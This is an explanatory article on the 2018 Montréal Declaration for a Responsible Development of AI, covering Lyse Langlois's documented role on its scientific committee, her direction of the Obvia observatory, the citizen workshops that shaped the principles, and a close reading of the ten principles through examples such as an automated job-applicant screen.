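# Lyse Langlois and the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI

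## The Declaration and Langlois's part in it

The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence (the Declaration) is a non-binding set of ten ethical principles for people who design, sell, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Université de Montréal published it on 4 December 2018, after a year of consultation with citizens and specialists. Lyse Langlois, a professor at Université Laval in Quebec City who studies ethics in organizations, sat on the committee of scholars responsible for the text. In a separate role, she has headed Obvia, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, since 2019. Obvia is a research network funded with public money from Quebec. Langlois's work on the committee is much less well documented than her work at Obvia.

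### A charter without legal force

The *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Université de Montréal, 2018) is an ethical charter, a non-binding document that states values and principles for developing or using AI. Its three objectives are to develop an ethical framework for AI, to guide the digital transition so that everyone benefits, and to open a national and international forum for discussion.

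The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI addresses any person, organization or company that wants to take part in the responsible development of AI. Taking part includes doing scientific or technical work, drafting regulations, and contesting an unwise project or alerting the public to it. The Declaration also addresses political representatives, elected or appointed, whose citizens expect them to put a framework in place quickly and anticipate the serious risks.

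The Declaration can sound more forceful than it is. Each principle has a list of numbered requirements, or sub-principles, most of which use the word "must". Under sub-principle 5.3, for example, the code of algorithms, including private ones, must always be accessible to the relevant public authorities for verification. This requirement would change how software companies operate if it were in a statute, but it has no such effect in the Declaration, which provides for no regulator, penalty or complaints procedure.

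The Declaration's writers called it an "open guidance document", to be revised as knowledge and techniques change and as users report back. *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from the Montréal AI research institute Mila, calls it a "set of ethical guidelines" and invites all citizens to sign it. Signing is voluntary. People can sign for themselves or on behalf of an organization or company through Université de Montréal's web page *I sign the Declaration*. An organization that signed and then ignored 5.3 would damage its credibility, but the Declaration provides no remedy against it.

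The Montréal Declaration states that its principles, although ethical, can be translated into political language and interpreted legally. An essay on Robohub, a robotics news site, goes further and describes the goal as a set of principles that would form the basis for new rules and laws, since current laws do not always suit the new situations. A legislature or regulator would have to adopt those rules and laws.

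Université de Montréal began the public work on 3 November 2017 by launching a co-construction process, according to its *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. In this process, experts draft principles, and citizens, professionals and other experts discuss and change them. The discussion started from a preliminary version based on seven values. A mid-term report came out in June 2018, and the final version, with ten principles, followed on 4 December. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funder, collaborated with the university on the publication. The longer *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence* describes the whole process in detail, and the university now offers the Declaration in ten languages.

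### The leaders and the scientific committee

The project started with Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at Université de Montréal who specializes in theories of democracy and social justice. *Marc-Antoine Dilhac*, a profile on the OECD's AI website, credits him with instigating the Declaration in 2017 and chairing its scientific committee. He also led the development committee, which was in charge of drafting. Christophe Abrassart, a professor in the university's School of Design, led the citizen deliberation. The two men were the project's scientific co-directors, and they led the analysis and the resulting recommendations with Pascale Lehoux, a professor of public health.

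Université de Montréal lists 14 people as the scientific team, half of them professors at that university. Besides the three leaders just named, these professors included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and then scientific director of Mila, and Catherine Régis, a scholar of health law with whom Langlois later wrote a chapter on ethical charters. Among the other members, Joëlle Pineau taught computer science and co-directed a laboratory at McGill University while running Facebook's AI lab in Montréal, and Peter Railton taught philosophy at the University of Michigan. Langlois was one of two members who held posts at Université Laval. The other was the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, who headed Quebec's commission on ethics in science and technology.

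The credits printed in the Declaration itself attribute the writing to a "multidisciplinary and inter-university scientific team" of 18 people, the same 14 plus Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin, François Laviolette, Marie Martel and Nathalie Voarino. Voarino was also the project's scientific coordinator, Martel belonged to the working group on citizen deliberation, and Laviolette, a computer scientist at Université Laval, was one of the experts the team consulted. Neither list includes an explanation of the difference. The web version of the text, Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, has the same 18 names and gives leaders' titles only to Dilhac and Abrassart. Langlois is on every version of the list, and no version specifies who wrote what.

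### What Langlois did

Langlois joined the committee as a scholar of work. According to Université Laval's *Lyse Langlois*, she has been a full professor in the Department of Industrial Relations since 2002, and her fields include human resources management and work ethics. At the time of the Declaration, she was also vice-dean of the Faculty of Social Sciences and director of the university's applied ethics institute, the Institut d'éthique appliquée (IDÉA). She also did research at CRIMT, an interuniversity centre on globalization and work. Université Laval lists her interests as including ethical leadership, models of ethical decision-making and the "formalization" of ethics. By formalization she means building a charter's principles into an organization's rules, processes and professional practice, an idea that is important in her later writing on AI.

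*Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, a page from Langlois's own research unit at Université Laval, gives the most specific account of her role. In one sentence, it says that she "participated in the validation" of the Declaration as a member of its scientific committee. The page gives the year as 2018 but doesn't describe what validation involved. The word ordinarily suggests reviewing and approving a text that other people drafted. It might cover more than that, since a committee member who comments on several drafts can change a text considerably without writing any of it. But a professor's page on her own university's website is unlikely to understate her contribution, so "validation" should be read more or less in its ordinary sense.

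This is compatible with the printed credits, which make the whole team responsible for the writing, because collective credit of this kind identifies who takes responsibility for a text without specifying who wrote which sentence. Langlois is one of the Declaration's credited contributors, but the evidence does not establish that she was its author or one of its leaders.

The project's page lists Langlois only under the scientific team, not among the leaders or in the working groups on deliberation and on analysis and recommendations. The same is true of nine of the 14 committee members, including Bengio and Régis. Most members therefore had no credited role beyond sitting on the committee, and the lists don't show how closely any of them read the drafts.

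No known source credits Langlois with a particular principle or passage. The Declaration's several lines on working conditions and on collaboration between people and machines could have come from any number of people. Langlois was the only one of the 14 with a listed post at a research centre on work, but two of the consulted experts, Gregor Murray and Nicolas Roby, came from the same centre, and the workforce was one of the five subjects that citizens discussed in the workshops.

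The workshops are no better as evidence of Langlois's part. Fifteen of the 21 people credited with helping to organize and run them were from Université Laval, but nothing in the credits connects these helpers with Langlois, and Maclure and Laviolette also worked there.

Her public remarks from the period do not clarify her part in the Declaration either. In 2019 Langlois gave an 11-minute talk at TEDxQuébec on whether we want to live in a world where AI serves human beings or the opposite. She used the image of a snail leaving traces across the web to convey the dangers she saw in large technology companies' marketing strategies. In her summary on her research unit's page, she places the talk just after the launch of Obvia and calls it "the beginning of my commitment" to research on AI's effects on society. She does not mention the Declaration in the summary.

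Taken literally, that remark means she began researching AI after the Declaration appeared, so she would have joined the committee as a specialist in applied ethics with little or no research on AI. The remark is weak evidence because it is retrospective and comes from a video description. Still, it fits the role of a reviewer better than that of a principal drafter. No known interview with her from 2017 to 2019 gives an insider's account of the committee's work.

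### Head of Obvia

Her position at Obvia is far better documented. The observatory was created in 2019 thanks to the Fonds de recherche du Québec, according to the university's news service (ULaval Nouvelles, 2024). *Consultation gouvernementale sur les priorités nationales en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, a submission to the Canadian government, gives the same year but attributes the initiative to the Quebec government (Saba and Langlois, 2025). The two accounts largely agree, since the Fonds is a provincial body.

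Obvia's own *État de la situation sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives a different founding date, 2018. In an early slide presentation, Langlois, already director general, announced that work would begin in summer 2019. Her sample questions included how to make sure that public bodies use AI responsibly and how to measure the effects of data centres on the climate.

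Obvia calls Langlois its founder as well as its executive director. "Founder" is a fair title, since she has directed the observatory from the start, though a public funder initiated it. Her research unit's page lists the funding as $22.5 million, and ULaval Nouvelles reported a $15 million grant for 2023 to 2028. According to The Korea Times (2025), Obvia has worked with some 300 academics from 12 Canadian universities, in fields including law, engineering and health. Langlois told the newspaper that the founding vision had not changed: "Developing AI is not enough. We must ensure that it truly benefits society."

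Obvia is a separate institution from the Declaration, with its own funding and research programme, but some of the same people have worked on both. Abrassart and two other members of the scientific committee, the computer scientist Sébastien Gambs and the legal scholar Vincent Gautrais, shared responsibility for chapters of Obvia's 2026 report. Langlois has written for Obvia about ethics in AI with Dilhac and about the major risks of generative AI with Bengio and Maclure. She has also advised governments. In 2023 she became co-lead of a working group on AI's effects on democracy, culture and the environment for the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, the province's innovation council. The results went to the Quebec government in February 2024.

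It is uncertain whether Langlois still runs Obvia in late 2026. In 2025 she left for a year at Korea University in Seoul, invited by its School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, and Tania Saba, a professor of industrial relations at Université de Montréal, became interim head. Langlois kept her title during the leave. The Korea Times interviewed her as Obvia's chief executive in December 2025, and Obvia described her as its director general and founder when she represented it that month at an international summit on AI standards in Seoul. The credits of Obvia's annual report, published in April 2026, list Saba as scientific director.

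Langlois became Obvia's director in 2019, and Saba began standing in for her in 2025. Her planned year in Korea should be over by now, but as of early December 2026 there is no known announcement of her return to the post or of a permanent successor.

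## How citizens and experts made the principles

The preliminary version came out at the close of a forum on AI and society, which Université de Montréal and the Fonds de recherche du Québec held in Montréal on 2 and 3 November 2017. The mid-term report of June 2018, Université de Montréal's *Bilan des délibérations citoyennes de la Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable* (2018), credits nine people with drafting the preliminary version, including Dilhac, Bengio, Lehoux and Pineau. All nine appear on the later list of the scientific committee. Langlois is not one of them, so her credited work on the committee concerned later versions of the text.

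### The seven values

The preliminary version has a short preamble and seven values, each with one sentence about what the development of AI should do:

- Well-being: aim ultimately at the well-being of all sentient beings.
- Autonomy: promote the autonomy of all human beings and keep responsible control over that of computer systems.
- Justice: promote justice and aim to eliminate discrimination, for instance by gender, age, sexual orientation, origin or religion.
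- Privacy: guarantee respect for privacy, and give users access to their personal data and to the types of information an algorithm draws on.
- Knowledge: promote critical thinking and protect people from propaganda and manipulation.
- Democracy: encourage informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate.
- Responsibility: have those who develop AI take responsibility by working against its risks.

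The drafters deliberately kept these sentences simple and hard to disagree with so that the public could interpret and complete them. In the workshops, the values served mainly as a vocabulary for describing ethical questions. The organizers illustrated this with Melody, a chatbot that gives medical diagnoses by phone. Whether a patient can understand a diagnosis without a doctor present is a question of autonomy, a wrong diagnosis raises a question of responsibility, and unequal access to doctors raises one of justice. Naming these questions doesn't settle what to do about Melody, since a society could instead spend the money on training more doctors. The organizers declined to rank the values in advance and left such choices to public discussion.

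### The case for asking the public

The organizers wanted proposals with reasons behind them, so they chose group discussions over an opinion poll, which would have been cheaper. They considered two standard objections to consulting the public on technical subjects: people know too little, and demagogues can play on their prejudices. They answered that lay people can discuss complex questions well under four conditions. Each group has to be diverse in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. Its members need reliable information beforehand. The discussion needs some form of moderation, because without it a group that starts out wary of AI tends to end up hostile to it. Finally, there have to be many small groups, because none of this works in a crowd.

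For the last condition, the organizers relied on a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has a right answer, each person finds it with the same probability *p*, greater than 1/2, and nobody influences anybody else. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and larger groups do better than small ones. If *p* is 0.6, a majority of three people is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If *p* is 0.4, that probability drops to 0.352, so the majority is less likely to be right than one person. The organizers conceded that people talking around a table do influence each other. They argued that a well-run discussion makes up for this by raising each person's probability of being right above 1/2, and that repeating the sessions has the same effect as enlarging the group.

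The organizers' argument from Condorcet's jury theorem has two weaknesses. They reported no measurements of anyone's competence before or after a discussion. The theorem also applies only where there is a right answer to find, and the organizers held that dilemmas about AI have no unique and final solutions because they involve choosing between values. Their simpler argument, that everyone should have a say in AI because it affects everyone, doesn't depend on the theorem.

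Experts were supposed to help the citizens reason without deciding for them. Specialists in computing, health or law supplied information. Ethicists clarified the issues and told participants which arguments were mistaken or biased, which could give an ethicist considerable influence over a table's discussion. Some experts also took part as ordinary participants, which the organizers hoped would make the others defer to them less. The published list of participants, which names only people who agreed to be named, includes six members of the scientific committee but not Langlois.

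### Inside a workshop

The first workshop began on 16 February 2018 at a winter school with about thirty students, according to Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*. Most of the others were "citizen cafés", three-hour meetings in public libraries that anyone could attend. Citizens also worked with experts and representatives of interested organizations at two full-day workshops, on 13 March at an arts centre in Montréal and on 6 April at the Musée de la civilisation in Quebec City.

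After an introduction to AI and its ethics, participants met in groups of 5 to 8, each with a facilitator, although the plan for the library cafés allowed up to 10. Each group read a short story set in Quebec in 2025. The organizers had written 18 of these stories, covering health, education, work, the smart city, and policing and the courts. Participants first wrote down the ethical issues they saw in the story, discussed them and chose two or three priorities. They then proposed measures for 2018 to 2020. Finally, they wrote the front page of an imaginary 2020 newspaper reporting that one of their measures had begun. The organizers included this step to make participants think about who would carry out the measure.

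In one education scenario, a teacher named Carmen hands out electronic bracelets to her sixth-grade class. Sensors in the bracelets and the pupils' tablets supply data to AlterEgo, an AI that tracks stress, attention and reading speed, spots children in difficulty and recommends exercises for each of them. The scenario includes a good reason for using it, which is that Carmen had noticed one boy's learning difficulties very late the year before. Participants at one table asked how long data had been collected on the pupils, who could see it, and whether a child would have to live with "his profile" for his whole time at school. Université de Montréal reported that one of the proposals they chose was training in digital literacy for professionals, students and parents. Another table with the same scenario wanted each school to have accredited staff who would bring AI in gradually.

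In the best-documented discussion, eight citizens met for three hours in a Montréal library to discuss a fictional city where barriers protect certain lanes so that self-driving cars can travel at 50 km/h. Cyclists and pedestrians protest by disrupting the lanes, knowing that the cars' software is set to protect people outside the vehicle. In the full version of the story, a man has secretly changed the setting on his partner's car to favour the driver, and the car severely injures a protester.

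The participants asked who would be responsible for an accident, but after about 45 minutes they voted with coloured stickers for other issues: the hacking of a centralized traffic system, the exclusion of poorer people, and the loss of spontaneity and freedom of movement. Security was not among the seven values, so they added it. They proposed training in "collective vigilance", perhaps as part of the driving licence, and a committee with real decision-making power over incidents and injustices. Their front page had a story about Quebec's public libraries launching a course in "autonomous mobility".

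The organizers considered this an advance on the usual debate about whom a self-driving car should hit. But they had written a story about barriers, bicycles and sharing the street because they wanted to get away from that debate, and a different story might well have produced different priorities.

At a full-day workshop in Montréal, one citizen and nearly ten researchers and experts discussed a logistics company that might cut 1,000 of its 3,000 jobs. Their front page announced an interministerial committee on the digital transition, support for co-operatives of self-employed workers, and a $2 billion insurance fund paid for out of productivity gains from AI. These proposals are closer to Langlois's field than anything else in the workshops, but there is no evidence that she took part in the discussion.

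### Who took part

About 15 workshops took place in three months, with more than 500 participants. Others contributed in writing. Université de Montréal's *Dévoilement des premiers résultats des délibérations citoyennes* (2018), the slides presenting the first results on 14 June, lists 85 answers to an online questionnaire and 15 briefs, articles and reports. Dilhac later told Canadian members of Parliament, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the team had held over 20 events in eight months, including some in Paris and Brussels. He also put attendance at more than 500, so that figure is probably a round minimum.

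Men and women took part in nearly equal numbers (122 to 105), though the count by sex covers fewer than half of those who attended. According to Université de Montréal, a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34 years old. They worked in fields including public administration, teaching, health care, information technology and transport, and 34% of those who answered the question named more than one sector. The libraries' local recruiting did the most to bring in the general public, while university faculties and research centres brought in people who developed or used AI.

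These participants chose to come, and they were younger and more educated than Quebec's population as a whole. Their votes therefore can't show what share of Quebecers would, for example, put privacy ahead of autonomy. The imbalance also matters because the organizers had made social diversity a condition of good discussion.

On 25 April, secondary-school pupils and retired people met at the Maison d'Haïti, a community centre in Montréal, to discuss a scenario about a smart refrigerator. They talked about cooking as a relationship between people and about the "touch of love" in it. No other group had raised these points when discussing the same scenario, which suggests that a different mix of people could add new ideas.

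Dilhac's circle faced the problem again when it ran an international deliberation on AI ethics for UNESCO in 2020. Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues (2021), in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA*, reported that 73% of the participants had a university degree and that 65% of those who answered a survey were aged 18 to 34. They responded that they had been looking for arguments on which people converge, not a representative sample. The same defence is reasonable for the Montréal workshops, as long as nobody cites the table counts as public opinion.

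### What the tables asked for

The organizers analysed the results of 45 discussion tables, which were divided among five subjects. They matched the issues that each table had made a priority to the seven values. For justice, they printed a total of 21, although their figures for the five subjects add up to 23.

| Value | Education (9) | Policing and courts (8) | Work (5) | Health (12) | Smart city (11) | All (45) |
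|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 6 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 29 |
| Autonomy | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| Privacy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| Well-being | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 23 |
| Knowledge | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 21 |
| Justice | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| Democracy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 16 |

Responsibility came first overall, but its lead came from the health tables. Health had more tables than any other field, and 10 of its 12 chose responsibility. Without the health tables, autonomy leads by 21 tables to 19. All five tables on work gave priority to justice, mostly because participants wanted a fair distribution of AI's benefits and hiring algorithms that don't discriminate. Democracy was a priority at 7 of the 11 smart-city tables, but at only one table each in health and education.

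The tables also agreed on 190 proposals. By Université de Montréal's count, 34 of the 45 tables proposed legal provisions, 29 proposed training, and 26 proposed new or existing institutions or other actors. Each of the three solutions came up in all five fields, though only one of the nine education tables proposed an institution or other actor. The count doesn't support the university's statement, in its summary, that all the tables had settled on three main solutions: legal provisions, training for everyone, and independent actors to manage AI.

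One group discussing parole decisions wanted a right to appeal to a human judge whenever a computer had made the decision. Eight of the health groups asked for ways to evaluate AI, mainly ethical certification. A group discussing smart refrigerators proposed a free telephone line for complaints of discrimination by connected objects. Most participants, whatever their subject, wanted a human to make the final decision.

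The written contributions raised similar concerns. Nearly all questionnaire respondents rejected autonomous weapons that kill people, and nearly all wanted to know who received their personal data. Most distrusted private companies, but some saw them as a safeguard against political control of AI. In one of the briefs, John McNally called for an observatory to monitor AI and propose standards. Obvia opened the following year, although no known evidence connects it with his suggestion.

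### From seven values to ten principles

By June 2018 the organizers had a list of possible additions to the preliminary version. Participants had complained that people forget the environmental impact of AI, such as the energy needed to store ever more data. They had used "justice" to mean both the avoidance of discrimination and the fair sharing of benefits, so the organizers suggested splitting it into two principles. The organizers also suggested a principle of prudence in response to worries about unreliable systems, hacking and blind trust in algorithms. They considered a principle of transparency too, under which people could understand a decision made by an algorithm and do something about it. Twice, participants warned that too much transparency might make systems easier to hack.

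The team planned to spend the autumn on subjects the first scenarios had barely covered, including the environment, propaganda, security and the arts. Université de Montréal lists a discussion with professionals from cultural organizations on 25 September, a workshop in Paris on 9 October, and a meeting with about 50 union officials and employees on 17 October about how AI changes work. It lists no autumn session specifically on the environment, so the principle on that subject may draw more on the spring workshops.

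The final Declaration kept most of the June suggestions, including well-being, autonomy, privacy, democracy and responsibility. Justice became equity and diversity, while prudence and environmental sustainability were new. Transparency is part of the democratic participation principle, which includes the requirements about explaining decisions and opening code to inspection. Knowledge is no longer a separate principle, and the Declaration deals with critical thinking and propaganda under autonomy.

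The tenth principle, solidarity, is harder to trace because the June list of possible principles doesn't include it. Its most likely source is a worry that came up in every field, that AI would weaken relationships between doctors and patients, teachers and pupils, or people generally.

The workshops changed the Declaration in ways that are easy to identify, but participants did not vote on principles or draft them. They raised issues, the organizers grouped these into candidate principles, and the scientific team wrote the text. Co-construction gave citizens much more influence over what the Declaration covers than over how it is worded.

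### Objections to the exercise

From the start, people asked whether the project was a rather pointless exercise for academics, whether there were already too many manifestos on AI ethics, and whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. The organizers printed these questions in the introduction to the June report.

Université de Montréal answered the charge of pointlessness by saying that the principles were only half of the project. The other half was recommendations for laws, professional codes and public policy, which legislators and professional bodies would then have to debate. The organizers admitted that governments often forget such reports as soon as they appear, and called for a permanent institution to continue the work. The university was promising later action that the Declaration itself did not require anyone to take.

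The organizers also took the complaint about manifestos seriously. More than 1,200 researchers had already signed the Asilomar principles, 23 guidelines for AI research from a 2017 conference, and reports from engineers, governments and parliaments had followed. The organizers shared a European advisory group's fear of "ethics shopping", in which companies move their work to places with the least demanding standards. They thought Montréal differed in the scale of its public participation and its use of scenarios about the future. That is a fair claim about the method, but it doesn't show that another set of principles would reduce ethics shopping.

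The objection about endorsement is the most serious. The organizers answered that deploring AI would neither stop it nor change its direction, whereas public deliberation might at least steer it. They asked critics to take part and not to undermine the effort. Participants could be quite radical. Some proposed a moratorium, and others wanted to nationalize AI. Still, the exercise favoured answers that accepted the use of AI. Its stated aim was to work out how to deploy AI responsibly in Quebec. In the AlterEgo scenario, the bracelets are already in the classroom, so a parent who thinks no school should monitor children's stress has to argue against what the story treats as settled.

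In a brief, Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine warned that the Declaration could become technocratic instead of truly democratic. Noiseau, Dilhac and their colleagues returned to this kind of criticism after the UNESCO project. They cited an earlier consultation on nanotechnology, whose organizers had excluded a participant because he rejected the technology outright and would not listen to the other side. In their own project, Indigenous participants objected that UNESCO had set the agenda before consulting them and that the results seemed predetermined. The Montréal participants also started from a text that experts had written, but the list of principles changed afterwards.

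## What the ten principles require

The ten principles that replaced the seven values have 62 sub-principles, from four under sustainable development to ten under democratic participation. The Declaration doesn't rank the sub-principles by difficulty. The right-hand column below lists the sub-principle under each principle that would probably require the largest change from companies or governments if they followed it to the letter.

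| Principle | Main requirement | Most demanding sub-principle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | AI systems must help the well-being of all sentient beings to grow. | 1.4: A system must not cause ill-being unless this leads to a greater well-being that nothing else could achieve. |
| 2. Autonomy | AI systems must respect people's autonomy and aim to give them more control over their lives. | 2.6: Developers must avoid making people dependent through attention-capturing techniques or confusing imitations of humans. |
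| 3. Privacy and intimacy | Privacy must be safe from AI systems and from systems that collect and store data. | 3.6: Providers must not make access to digital services conditional on people giving up control or ownership of their data. |
| 4. Solidarity | AI development must be compatible with bonds between people and between generations. | 4.3: AI systems should not replace people in work that depends on good human relationships. |
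| 5. Democratic participation | AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable, accessible and open to democratic control. | 5.3: The relevant public authorities and stakeholders must always have access to the code, even private code. |
| 6. Equity | AI systems must contribute to a just and equitable society. | 6.2: AI development must help eliminate domination based on power, wealth or knowledge. |
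| 7. Diversity inclusion | AI systems must be compatible with social and cultural diversity and must not narrow people's choices in life. | 7.6: Each type of service must have a varied supply of AI systems, so that no monopoly forms in practice. |
| 8. Caution | Everyone who develops AI must anticipate its harmful consequences as far as possible and act to avoid them. | 8.3: Before release, even free systems must meet strict requirements for reliability, security and integrity. |
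| 9. Responsibility | AI systems must not lessen human responsibility for decisions. | 9.2: A human being must make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation, where time and circumstance permit. |
| 10. Sustainable development | AI development and use must ensure strong environmental sustainability. | 10.1: Hardware and data centres must aim for the greatest energy efficiency and lower emissions over their whole life cycle. |

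The eighth principle is called "caution" in the table of contents of Université de Montréal's English version and "prudence" on its own page.

A single team of developers can act on 2.6 by removing a feature that keeps people scrolling, but 7.6 is a task for a competition authority because one team can't prevent a monopoly.

The sustainability principle is stricter than its sub-principles. It calls for "strong" sustainability, which the glossary defines as keeping resource use and pollution within the planet's limits, without treating artificial capital as a substitute for lost natural resources. Sub-principle 10.1 is mostly about efficiency. If engineers halve the energy a system needs for each query and people then send three times as many queries, total consumption rises by half. The glossary has an entry on this "rebound effect", but none of the four sub-principles mentions it.

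In *Responsible AI*, a legal critique from McGill University, Raso (2024) objects that the Declaration treats AI's harms as future risks, although algorithms had already harmed people, and that it puts no effective limits on present uses. The Declaration does prohibit some uses; under 2.2, for example, nobody may use AI to impose a lifestyle on people through oppressive surveillance. But it bans no specific technology, such as facial recognition by the police, and a police force could argue that its own surveillance is not "oppressive".

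### The reading rules

The principles have no fixed ranking, but their weight can vary with the circumstances. In testimony to members of Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, Dilhac said that privacy is generally a matter of human dignity but may weigh less in medicine if the use of data improves patients' health and each patient consents. The first condition comes from the well-being principle and the second from autonomy. A hospital that sold patients' records to an advertiser would fail the first condition even if the patients had agreed.

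Readers must also interpret the principles consistently, so that conflicts don't prevent anyone from applying them. As a general rule, one principle stops applying where another's field begins. Raso compares this to the "watertight compartments" of Canadian constitutional law, the idea that federal and provincial powers belong in separate fields. The rule is of limited use because the fields of the ten principles overlap. Dilhac's patient, for example, falls under at least three of them at once, and his case is settled by weighing one principle against another rather than by finding a boundary between them.

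People may interpret the principles in different ways, as long as each interpretation is coherent. The preamble gives them a guiding purpose, which is to protect fundamental human capacities and help people fulfil them, with attention to the social, cultural, political and legal context.

The demand for coherence does rule out some readings. For example, 6.1 forbids AI systems that create or reproduce discrimination based on sexual or ethnic differences, among others. Raso is therefore wrong to argue that hierarchies of race or gender "appear perfectly acceptable" because 6.2 covers only domination based on power, wealth or knowledge.

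Her question about 1.4, who decides which "superior well-being" outweighs the ill-being that a system causes, is much harder to answer. An employer could claim that faster deliveries to 50,000 customers justify software that makes 50 warehouse workers anxious, and 1.4 does not require the people who suffer to be the ones who gain. Sub-principle 1.5 favours the workers, since the use of AI should not add to stress or anxiety, but neither the text nor the reading rules establish which sub-principle prevails.

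The text is also open to revision. Some of its writers met on 1 February 2023 to discuss how to put it into practice, but in June 2026 the Université de Montréal website still had the 2018 wording.

### Open code and dangerous code

Sub-principle 5.5 requires public authorities to make the code of their decision-making algorithms accessible to everyone, except for algorithms that "present a high risk of serious danger if misused". The exception avoids a conflict with 8.2, under which it is prudent to restrict access to an algorithm when its misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety.

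The exception fits 8.2 more closely in the French version, *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018), where both sub-principles depend on a serious danger with a high probability. But in both languages, only 8.2 is limited to public health and safety.

A tax agency, for example, might want to hide the algorithm that selects returns for audit, because cheats could study it to avoid detection. Public health and safety are not at stake, so the agency couldn't justify secrecy under 8.2. It could still invoke the exception in 5.5 by calling the lost revenue a serious danger, and the Declaration doesn't say who would check that claim. But the agency would still have to show its code to the relevant public authorities and stakeholders, because 5.3 has no exception. The glossary doesn't define "stakeholders",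 so a taxpayer facing an audit could claim to be one.

Reading the code might not help that taxpayer much. Raso argues that software, databases, officials and institutions together produce a government decision. The Declaration's glossary also says that a system's performance depends on its training data, which 5.5 does not require anyone to publish.

Under 5.10, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. This creates a similar conflict with 8.2, but here the Declaration has no exception. A laboratory whose new model could help people attack hospital computers would have to weigh the two provisions itself. The case for restriction looks stronger if the danger is serious and probable, but the laboratory would be judging its own work.

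### When nobody is to blame

Under 9.1, only human beings can bear responsibility for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations. Under 9.5, if a reliable system causes harm when used as intended, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it. The two clauses don't contradict each other, since 9.1 rules out blaming machines without guaranteeing that any person will deserve blame, but together they can leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible.

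Porter, Ryan and Habli call this a responsibility gap in their work on increasingly autonomous systems. One practical remedy is to keep a human "in the loop", but they warn that the nearest operator may then unfairly take the blame for a malfunction he or she could hardly control or understand. Their warning is a good argument for 9.5. A nurse who follows a reliable system's advice in the normal way shouldn't be blamed just because she was the last person to use it.

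The glossary defines reliability too loosely, as a probability of success between 51% and 100%, "strictly superior to chance". A system that gets 45 of every 100 cases wrong would qualify. The threshold is also a poor measure of chance unless there are two equally likely outcomes. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that declares everybody healthy is right 99% of the time but never identifies a sick person.

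Reading 9.5 consistently with the other principles can narrow the gap. Under 8.3, a system must meet strict reliability requirements before it goes on the market, so a company that sold the 55% system would already have broken the Declaration and could hardly rely on 9.5. Under 9.4, people remain responsible if their negligence allows an AI system to commit an offence. The French text of 9.5 is about "faute", or fault, and an insurance fund can compensate a victim without finding anyone at fault. Such a fund would fit 4.6, on sharing risks, but the Declaration doesn't call for one.

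Raso's remedy is to give specific obligations to specific people within a system, such as those who build its databases or train its front-line staff. This seems better than the blanket rule in 9.5, because an investigator could check whether each person had met their obligations.

### A system that screens job applicants

Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to a company. An AI system trained on the company's past hiring passes 200 applications to a recruiter and rejects the other 600 automatically.

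Under sub-principle 5.8, any person using a service should know whether an AI system made a decision that affects them. The 600 rejected applicants should therefore learn that software turned them down. An applicant who fills in an online form is using the service, though a company could object that only the recruiter is. The sub-principle doesn't specify whether notice must come before or after the decision.

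The applicants should also get reasons. Under 5.2, a justification consists of the most important factors behind the decision, in language they understand and in the form "we would demand of a human" who made the same kind of decision. "Your score was 43" would fail. "The job requires a forklift licence and you don't have one" would pass if that really was the reason, since the glossary requires reasons that motivated the decision. The standard is what we would demand of a human recruiter, which can be more than recruiters usually provide, so it would not be enough for the company to reply that applicants rejected by a person often get no reasons either.

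Now suppose the system passed 120 men and 80 women, or 30% of the men and 20% of the women. Under 6.1, designers must build and train AI systems so that they don't "create, reinforce, or reproduce" discrimination. The word "reproduce" means that if the company's recruiters used to favour men, a system that learned to do the same violates 6.1 even if it is no worse than they were. The figures alone don't prove discrimination, because the men might have had more of the required qualifications. The Declaration has no numerical test for discrimination, so the company would have to find one elsewhere and investigate the gap.

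The automatic rejections are the clearest problem. They are final decisions for 600 people, and a job affects someone's quality of life, so 9.2 requires a human being to make them. The English text makes an exception where time and circumstance don't permit this, but at three minutes each, a recruiter could review 600 applications in 30 hours, which is inconvenient but feasible. The French text has no such exception, but it uses "devrait" (should) where the English uses "must". Neither version includes a rule on which language prevails. In both, the decision should be free and informed, so a recruiter who approved all 600 rejections with one click wouldn't satisfy 9.2.

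The company could keep using the system to sort the applications, as long as a person then read them. It would save much less time than it had hoped.

A system that accurately copies biased hiring does what its designers expected, so it may well be "reliable" in the glossary's sense. If so, 9.5 read alone would excuse the people behind discrimination that 6.1 forbids. The demand for coherence is a good reason to reject that reading.

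### From principles to questions

*Ethical reflection guide on AIS* (Marchildon, Jacob and Marcoux, 2021; English translation 2025) turns the ten principles into 41 questions for teams that design, run or manage AI systems. An organization that wanted a tool based on the Declaration commissioned the guide from Obvia. The three researchers who wrote it thank Langlois, among others, for comments on earlier drafts.

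Each question has the same six possible answers: a lot, somewhat, very little, no, don't know and not applicable. Teams also have space to explain their answers and propose improvements. Privacy has the most questions, seven, while equity, diversity, responsibility and sustainable development have three each.

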